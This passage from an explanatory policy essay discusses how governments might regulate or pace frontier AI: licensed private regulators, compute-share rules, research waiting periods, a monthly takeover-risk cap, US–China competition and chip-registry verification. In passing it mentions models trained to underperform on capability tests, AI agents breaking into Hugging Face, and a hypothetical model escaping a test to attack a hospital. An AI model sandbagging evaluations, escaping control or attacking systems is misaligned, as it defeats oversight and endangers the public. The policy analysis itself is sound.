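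Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says in the article that companies have no room to refuse to cooperate once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. If she is right, the 30-day tests are less voluntary than the order suggests. This makes the framework stronger than a pledge, but companies cannot know in advance what will lead to a restriction. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for its criteria and questioning the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

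Winter and Bullock deliberately left new emergency powers out of their proposals. They think the government was already misusing such powers against Anthropic in its contract dispute with the Pentagon. Yet they admit that a government might need to cut off a company or force it to change a model in a real emergency. Court review can reduce the danger of abuse but not remove it, because the power is only useful if officials can act before anyone has examined all the evidence.

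### Licensed private regulators

In a regulatory market, the government sets the result it wants and private firms compete to achieve it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed this for AI, and Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, has a related plan. For example, the government might set a maximum chance that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. It would license several private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one and follow its rules. The government would revoke the licence of any regulator that got bad results. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act are a version of this idea.

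Private regulators could be much faster than an agency. They could change a test within days of a new discovery, pay salaries closer to those at AI companies, and use AI tools that a government department might take years to approve.

Competition could also push regulators towards leniency, since a developer will prefer the regulator that causes it the least trouble, as steamboat owners did after 1838 when they could choose among inspectors. The government is supposed to prevent this leniency by judging regulators on their results, but catastrophes are too rare for that to work. If a lax regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, the regulator has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years. A stricter regulator whose clients pose a tenth of that risk has about a 99 per cent chance, so the government could seldom tell the two apart from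 ten years of results.

Officials would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires the same scarce experts as regulating developers directly. Winter and Bullock support a well-designed scheme of this kind, but point out that Hadfield and Clark's proposal and Ball's both depend on a highly competent and well-funded government office. With private regulators, the government needs fewer people, but those people must be at least as skilled.

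### Preparing now and deciding later

"Radical optionality" is Winter and Bullock's name for a strategy of preparing to regulate AI without yet imposing strict limits. They assume a real possibility that AI will change society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will do or which rules would suit them, but governments will have to oversee AI because of its military importance. Building the necessary institutions takes years, so waiting for certainty would leave too little time.

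Under the first part of their programme, developers would publish what is safe to disclose and report sensitive details to a federal agency, and auditors would check both. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of retaliation, even if no law had been broken. EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act since August 2026, but it generally does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. Winter and Bullock think releasing a model like Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal in the United States, although it could have done great harm.

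The government would also hire more experts than it currently needs, pay them better and keep a reserve of private specialists to call on in a crisis. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of CAISI, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little. They would spend an "almost unlimited" amount, because they think a measure is worth its cost even if it has only a 5 per cent chance of helping. But few people can evaluate frontier models, and a government that hired many of them might take some from the companies' own safety teams.

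Winter and Bullock would also leave state laws in place until Congress decides what should replace them. They object to stricter rules now because governments predict technology badly and find it hard to abandon a rule once they adopt it. Critics who are warier of regulation fear that an agency with more staff and information will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that collecting reports and running tests gives officials little power to abuse, and that an unprepared government is more likely to overreact.

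Governments can regulate sooner if they prepare in advance. Suppose a government needs 12 months to pass a law, 12 to write the detailed rules, and 12 to recruit staff and develop tests. Doing these one after another takes 36 months, during which time horizons would grow about a thousandfold at METR's November rate. If the government recruits staff and develops tests in advance, the wait falls to 24 months and the growth to about a hundredfold. If the legislature has also already authorised the agency to write rules when it finds a serious danger, the wait falls to 12 months and the growth to about tenfold.

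Most of the possible time savings therefore require legislators to give agencies powers in advance, as well as money. Winter and Bullock favour flexible powers for agencies, but most of their concrete proposals are about information and staff. A government that adopted only those proposals could still have to wait for Congress before acting on a model it knew was dangerous.

They also do not say what evidence should end the period of preparation. Their essay appeared on 20 April 2026, less than two weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence for compulsory testing. The break-ins that summer strengthened the case. People who oppose regulation can always ask for more evidence if nobody has said how much is enough. Legislators could prevent this by naming the test results or incidents that would bring stricter rules into force, and by debating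 those rules before they are needed.

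## Slowing development so that rules can catch up

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The letter makes no other request and does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It later reached 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories want the tools ready in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

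In June, before the open letter from frontier lab employees, Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed at the time that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its code. OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face a week before the letter. In a company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it then backed the letter's aim but expected the need to arise only "at some point in the future".

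Slower development would help legislators in the same way as faster legislation. If time horizons took twice as long to double, they would grow only as much during a two-year legal process as they now do in one year.

Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing is easier to support than to define. Unlike a pause, pacing lets development continue at a chosen speed, so somebody has to decide how to measure that speed and what to do about a company that exceeds it.

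### Pausing, or rationing computing power

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project about a week after the letter, offers four options. The group is confident that strict limits should apply once a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and some members would impose the limits immediately.

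The options rely mainly on auditors who work inside the companies and can see what employees see. METR has this kind of access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic chose to grant it. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project proposal points out that a company could cooperate while the findings are harmless, then restrict access when an audit threatens a training run. These auditors would need a legal right of entry, like the one bank examiners have.

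The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those used only inside companies. A government could enforce it by letting companies use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers. Auditors would check that the customers were real and that all other chips were idle. A company could cheat by having a friendly firm pose as a customer, generate training data and send it back. It could also stockpile data before the pause began, which might not break the rule. The group treats a pause as a stopgap because all the extra time comes while models are at the level of ability they had reached when it started.

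Under the next option, a company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. A company with 100,000 chips could use at most 5,000 to develop stronger models. Auditors would check that the customer work was genuine and that the company did not train on customers' data.

Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also makes models more capable. AI Futures Project would avoid most arguments about what counts as safety research by requiring companies to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then pay for the computing while its rivals could use the results. But companies may keep their best methods out of the safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make that research less useful. The group would start with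 a safety share of about 5 per cent and raise it once the publication rules were working.

Officials would adjust the shares based on tests of how fast models were improving. Companies could also cheat by training models to do badly on these tests. Auditors could check for this by retraining a model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability emerged.

The delay from fixed shares comes mostly early, while models are still relatively weak. A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. Suppose a company cut its capability research from 50 to 5 per cent of its computing power. If its total computing power doubled every six months, it would be using as much for that research as before the cut in about 20 months.

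The safety research need not slow development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a rule that moves chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, without changing when new capabilities arrive. In the model, the rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, within one point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. The result depends on how much service customers can be made to give up. If the result is right, a 70 per cent minimum for customers protects what might be the least disruptive source of computing power for safety research.

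### Keeping new models out of research

A government could instead let companies train new models but forbid them to use any model less than nine months old for AI research. Auditors would have to examine how staff used each model and decide whether that use counted as research. Companies could relabel research as testing, or argue about when training ended. For example, a developer that kept refining a model for months might count the nine months from its first version.

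This rule slows development most when progress is fastest. A nine-month-old model has a time horizon less than a fifth as long as the newest model's if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about two-fifths as long if they double every seven months. The rule therefore adds more of the extra time late, when models are most capable. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could readily accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

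It would also encourage companies to release models to the public before using them in their own research, the reverse of what happened with Mythos Preview. But another reader of the AI Futures Project proposal worries that abilities would build up without enough practical experience of how the new models behave.

### A cap of one per cent a month

The last option limits danger directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its average below a cap.

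AI Futures Project illustrates the cap with the example that Gan used to calibrate the race model: three companies, 18 months of development at full speed, and a 75 per cent risk of takeover that regulation could reduce to about 40 per cent. If *N* companies each run the same independent risk *p* in each of *M* months, the total risk *R* satisfies

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NM*) = *R*.

With *R* = 0.4, *N* = 3 and *M* = 18, there are 54 company-months, so

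*p* = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.0094,

or roughly 1 per cent a month. The 18 months and the 40 per cent are judgments, and the group says it is highly uncertain about the speed and the difficulty of the problem. The number of companies is an assumption about the future. Equal, independent risks are a simplification, and the group would allow a higher maximum in the later, more dangerous months if the early ones were safer.

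| Companies | Months | Total risk accepted | Monthly cap per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 40% | 0.94% |
| 3 | 30 | 40% | 0.57% |
| 5 | 18 | 40% | 0.57% |
| 3 | 18 | 10% | 0.19% |

The 18-month figure is for development at full speed, but the cap is meant to slow it down. If development took 30 months and each company ran a 1 per cent risk every month, the total risk would be about 60 per cent. A regulator would have to lower the monthly limit as the expected period grew, or set a limit for the whole period.

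Even a 1 per cent cap permits a very high risk. The FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread over the hours in a month, the AI cap is about 14,000 times higher, and the disaster would be much worse.

In principle, the extra time comes when the danger is greatest, which is probably late in development. A company could also lower its risk without slowing down, for example by using a safer but less efficient method. But the company could mislead or pressure the assessors, and a government could favour one company without anyone being able to prove it. Such manipulation and favouritism are harder with a chip count.

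In August the group considered a well-run risk cap the ideal. By 30 November its blog had published Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), which argued against relying on safety cases to decide when to stop. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies under pressure to continue would probably get approval on weak arguments. Approving models one at a time also does not address the theft of a company's methods. Westover would begin with a cruder rule, such as a six-month delay before a company can use a new model in AI research.

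### Anthropic's fourteen days

Amodei once thought slowing down made little sense because, as he explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By 2026, he thought models were capable enough to study and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

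His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic would wait only 14 days, as an experiment. The company had also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

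Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to forecast the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their figures are not an independent check. The forecasts assume that a company keeps to the waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
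|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock forecast that each day of a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a government would have to impose a wait of nearly six months to delay superintelligence by one year, the lower end of what Amodei wanted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise wholly inadequate.

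The six-week training delay matters even less to the forecast. Lifland expects it to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued the rest of its research. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can set one company back against its rivals and still hardly change when the technology arrives.

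Anthropic used the delay to move more staff to security and monitoring and to fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had finished a round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders cannot tell, but METR's evaluators inside the company may be able to.

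### Nobody in a position to stop

Anthropic's small step is consistent with the argument of Rosenbacke and colleagues that nobody in the industry is in a position to stop it alone. A company that pauses could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Anthropic's investors have also funded it to move quickly. By one estimate, it made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, many with commitments that run for years. States can regulate only within their borders, and evaluators can warn but cannot halt development.

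Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to name the person who can stop a system, and to publish how long it takes to build its models and how long it takes to check them. They do not ask anyone to slow down, and a company can take these steps without giving rivals an advantage. A widening gap between the two times would show that checking was falling behind. Publishing the times would not close the gap, so the researchers would later add an outside supervisor with the authority to stop a system, first by contract and then by law.

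Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks one company could do more by stopping capability research, moving its researchers to safety and product work, and resuming if no rival followed. The company would then risk losing months of progress instead of permanent defeat. Irving concedes that a conditional promise is hard to keep, because the company would have to judge ambiguous evidence about its rivals' response. Investors also do not always punish restraint immediately. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, though one morning's prices are weak evidence.

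### What a slowdown would cost

The most obvious drawback of slowing development is that AI's benefits would arrive later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He rejects a complete pause because it would delay such cures and because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. Rules that set aside computing power for customers would at least keep existing models available, so doctors could keep using their current AI tools while patients waited longer for new discoveries.

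Some opponents fear that a pause would become permanent. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) replies that people are unlikely to forget a technology that could do them so much good. Grace also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. That comparison depends on the size of the danger, and someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand could reasonably give more weight to the cures that regulation would delay.

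The opposite worry is that investment continues during a pause and computing power accumulates. If computing power doubles every six months, companies will have four times as much after a one-year pause and 16 times as much after two years. They could switch all of it to research on the day the restriction ended, and development might then go faster than if nobody had paused. A government could reduce this danger by lifting the limits gradually or by also restricting chip purchases.

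The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers low-regret measures, which are worth taking even if a slowdown proves unnecessary. Anthropic's security repairs fit that description, and so would a legal right of access for auditors. Such measures would not themselves slow development, but a government would need some of them before it could enforce a slowdown.

### Legal authority, and the time it takes to get it

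The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already make companies slow down with little preparation. A reader of its post disputes this. No federal statute mentions limits on training or on how companies divide their computing power. Officials might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court has refused to let presidents use it for peacetime tariffs. They might also try the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote it to increase factory production, so it would be an odd basis for restricting data centres.

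The reader expects public consultation on a detailed rule to take 12 to 24 months even with a suitable statute in place, after which a judge could suspend the rule. Without a statute, the whole process might take four to six years. Another reader answers that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The June order against two of Anthropic's models needed no new law, but it only limited who could use them and did not restrict what the company could train.

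Many supporters think there is far less time than that. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, estimates that superintelligence could arrive in early 2028 without a slowdown, and wants strong limits or a pause within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic therefore recommends persuading the companies directly or lobbying California, and would turn to the federal government mainly if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

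A voluntary agreement might need government action too. Amodei says that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Congress could permit narrow agreements on safety and speed much more easily than it could design a full system of limits. The sceptical reader advises starting to draft a bill for those limits now, because legislation takes longest and nothing else can be enforced without it.

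## Whether one country can regulate while others race

Opponents of strict American AI rules often argue that such rules would give China the lead. In May 2026, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI testing for a similar reason. In the strongest version of the argument, frontier models are dangerous, but a national rule binds only the companies within that country's reach. If the rule slows those companies down, foreign rivals catch up and build the same dangerous models anyway, so the country loses its lead and its people are no safer.

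In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and that arriving first brings more security than haste destroys. The argument also assumes that rivals would not adopt similar rules.

### How large the lead is

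In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, in five fields including cybersecurity and mathematics. It estimated each model's ability from the questions the model answered correctly. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included private ones that developers can't easily train for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern. Models with published weights were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

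Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The gap narrowed in the second half of 2026. Axios reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding (work on the visible part of a website). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on a widely used index in October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December.

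The lead also varies by skill. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was well behind American models at exploiting software flaws, although it had beaten them at front-end coding. All these figures compare released models, for which three to eight months is a fair estimate of the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have much stronger models in internal use, and outsiders know even less about Chinese companies' internal models.

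### How much of the lead a rule would cost

The table compares the delay from several kinds of rule with leads of eight and three months. The figure for the waiting period is Gould and Bostock's forecast of how much later superintelligence would arrive.

| Rule | Delay | Share of an eight-month lead | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework and yearly audit | Close to none | Close to none | Close to none |
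| Government tests for 30 days before release | 30 days | 12% | 33% |
| Wait of 60 days before a new model can help with research | 126 days | 52% | 138% |
| One-year pause | 365 days | 150% | 400% |

The objection is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a weak one against audits, incident reports and better security. The table's second row overstates how much testing would slow a developer, because the developer can keep using the model in its own research while officials examine it.

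Abiri goes further, arguing that good rules often speed up innovation because clear duties reduce uncertainty for investors. Much of the research behind this claim concerns pollution rules, which generally had small effects on competitiveness. That offers some reassurance that requiring audits would not hurt competitiveness much. But a carmaker had years to turn an emissions standard into a better engine, while an AI developer could lose its lead in a few months, so the comparison is weak evidence about rules that hold back training.

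### China's own rules

China regulates AI too. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The output must also respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible to users, and others go in the file's metadata. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and monitoring its risks.

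China's rules can delay a chatbot's release, but they focus on content and public services. The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a powerful model used only internally. American and European law also have trouble covering such models.

Competition has weakened Chinese rules as well. According to Abiri, the final Interim Measures dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand that all output be accurate. Reuters judged the result "far less onerous". Because the Chinese government does not deliberate in public, Abiri has to infer its motives from its statements and successive drafts. But if fear of the United States did lead China to relax its rules, American restraint might make it easier for Chinese officials to tighten them again.

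Chinese developers also take some precautions of their own. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the reduction removed only a small part of the gain.

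### Whether a lead makes a country safer

Abiri's main evidence that leads do not last is how quickly the gap in test scores between American and Chinese models narrowed. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This happened even though American companies attracted almost 12 times as much private investment as Chinese companies in 2024. Knowledge spreads through published models, theft and researchers who change jobs, and falling costs make it easier for followers to repeat an achievement.

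A small gap in scores can correspond to a long gap in time, because scores converge on tests where the best models already get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's figures suggest that others match each American advance within months, but that American companies have kept making the next one first. A rule that slowed those companies for long enough could therefore end their lead.

A short lead could also be worth more in future. At the rate METR reported in November, time horizons grow nearly fivefold in eight months. If a model could take over most AI research, the first country to have one might pull further ahead before its rivals caught up. Abiri grants that giving up regulation could be rational if a year's advantage were decisive, but argues that unregulated AI would make countries less secure, in the near term by helping hackers and propagandists, later by helping people make biological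 weapons, and eventually by producing systems that nobody can control.

Whether one country's rule reduces the risk of losing control of AI depends on how rivals react. Suppose American and Chinese developers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both countries, which makes the total risk 36 per cent. An American rule that halves American developers' risk would reduce the total to 28 per cent if the Chinese developers' risk stayed the same. The same rule in both countries would reduce it to 19 per cent. But if the American rule led Chinese developers to take more risks, and their chance of causing a catastrophe rose to about 29 per cent, the total would return to 36 per cent.

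This calculation leaves out the harm a hostile government could do with the best AI, which many American officials fear most. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe could reasonably accept more danger to avoid it. But that fear does not justify abandoning rules that cause little or no delay.

A national rule mainly delays deliberate misuse. If American companies guard a dangerous skill well, criminals may have to wait until somebody publishes the weights of a model that has it. The delay helps against cyberattacks because defenders can use the guarded models to find and repair flaws first. It helps much less against a pathogen, since a few months are rarely enough to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute warns that open models' growing skill at cyberattacks creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according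 to The Decoder.

### Slowing rivals who copy

American rules that slow American developers may slow Chinese developers too, because the Chinese developers learn from American models and can distil them or steal weights and research. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

On those figures, Chinese developers with nothing new to copy would make four to eight months' worth of progress in 12 months, or between a third and two-thirds of the frontier's usual speed. American companies could slow to nearly that speed without their lead shrinking, but not all the way, because even slower American research would give rivals something to copy.

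Poor security strengthens the case for slowing down. In 2024, Belfield reported that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not a state. According to the AI Futures Project, companies were still far from being able to resist a state in 2026. If Chinese spies can copy a model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead does not create much of a lead. The AI Futures Project thinks developing more slowly while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when the most dangerous models arrive.

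The weak point is the estimate of how much Chinese developers depend on copying American models. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's poor results on hacking tests fit the accusation, but they don't prove it, because a company that had put less effort into training its model to hack could get the same results. If Chinese companies come to rely mainly on their own research, or take the lead, slower American progress will hardly affect them.

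The design of a rule also affects how much rivals can copy. A developer can distil a model only if it can obtain the model's answers. A ban on using new models in research could lead companies to release them to the public sooner, which would give rivals more to copy. A rule that delayed release would give rivals less to copy, but it would not stop the theft of a model in internal use.

### Countries that import their models

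Most governments have no lead in AI to lose by regulating, because nobody builds frontier models in their territory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of 20 of them, including the European Union, on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, bans and serious incident reporting.

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Several had bodies that could test models, but almost none of these bodies could act on the results. Bans covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as model capabilities, so enforcement usually has to wait until harm has occurred.

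Such countries can still fine a local firm that misuses a model or stop a hospital from buying one, but they have much less influence over how a foreign company trains its models. Leicht argues that they should concentrate on how their own citizens and companies use AI, since they cannot bind an American government determined to keep control of its industry. This advice is sensible for health care and schools, but it does not address every danger. As Schwab and colleagues point out, the training data and safety training largely determine whether a model can generate sexual images of children, and people can then use it in any country where it is available. Some governments are trying to impose duties on developers anyway, and Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules in the survey.

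The EU has a better chance because companies want access to its market. Its data protection law changed practices worldwide, since firms that had rebuilt their systems for Europe had little reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules will not spread in the same way, because a developer can sell an identical model everywhere, give European customers full documentation and tell everyone else much less. They also describe the reply that the EU's Code of Practice applies its safety measures to the model itself, so developers that sign the Code would follow it everywhere because making a different model for each market would be expensive.

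Both arguments are predictions about what companies will find cheapest, and each may hold for different duties. If a developer removes knowledge of dangerous pathogens from a model to satisfy the EU, users in Brazil get the safer model too. But the developer can switch on a filter for European users alone. Measures to prevent theft of a model's weights protect customers everywhere, because thieves could use stolen weights in any country. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how much the office will change products outside Europe.

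### What an agreement would have to check

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could safely gain at most about a year by holding back alone, whereas an international agreement might provide years or even decades. But each side would need to know that the other was complying, and satellites cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing.

Belfield proposes that each government first require companies to give notice of large training runs, and operators of big data centres to send auditors regular reports on how their chips are used. An international agency would then check that the national systems worked. Every advanced chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would make random visits to confirm that chips were where their owners said.

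An auditor could detect an undeclared training run by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the data it is processing.

Random checks can work well for registered chips. At the speed the European Commission assumes, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 weeks on 28,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a country had 5 million such chips, those 28,000 would be about 0.56 per cent of the total. If the operator could not fake an answer, the chance that *n* random checks found at least one of them would be

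1 − (1 − 0.0056)^*n*,

which reaches 95 per cent after roughly 530 checks.

The calculation does not cover chips missing from the registry, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute". Inspectors could make 10,000 checks of registered chips and never test a hidden one. The registry would have to be accurate to within a fraction of 1 per cent to rule out a secret run of this size, and more accurate still if better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

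The checks needed also depend on what an agreement restricts. A total pause is easier to monitor if countries agree to switch most of their chips off. If an agreement let companies serve customers but not train new models, inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart. They might use network taps, which monitor traffic between chips, or alter data centres so that they can only run existing models. The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop this equipment now, because a state could tamper with its own hardware and might defeat methods that work well against a company.

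Belfield would reward compliance by letting only countries with certified safety systems import advanced chips. This incentive depends on foreign chips remaining much better than anything China can make. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If they caught up, access to foreign chips would be a weaker reward, and the registry would need reliable records from Chinese factories.

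### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. They have not announced any limit on what either may train. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments and gives November as the date for the next round of talks. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs but noted that some experts considered the working groups important because they could stop problems from escalating.

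A channel for governments to warn each other about AI incidents could be useful even without inspectors. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. A quick warning from the US government could prevent retaliation and help the hospital limit the damage. But how soon it could send one would depend on how quickly the company reported the escape.

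The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this would work. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, since an inspector who found a person in a command room could not tell whether that person was making the decisions.

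Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These controls may protect the American lead, but they give Chinese companies more reason to make chips that no foreign registry would record. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
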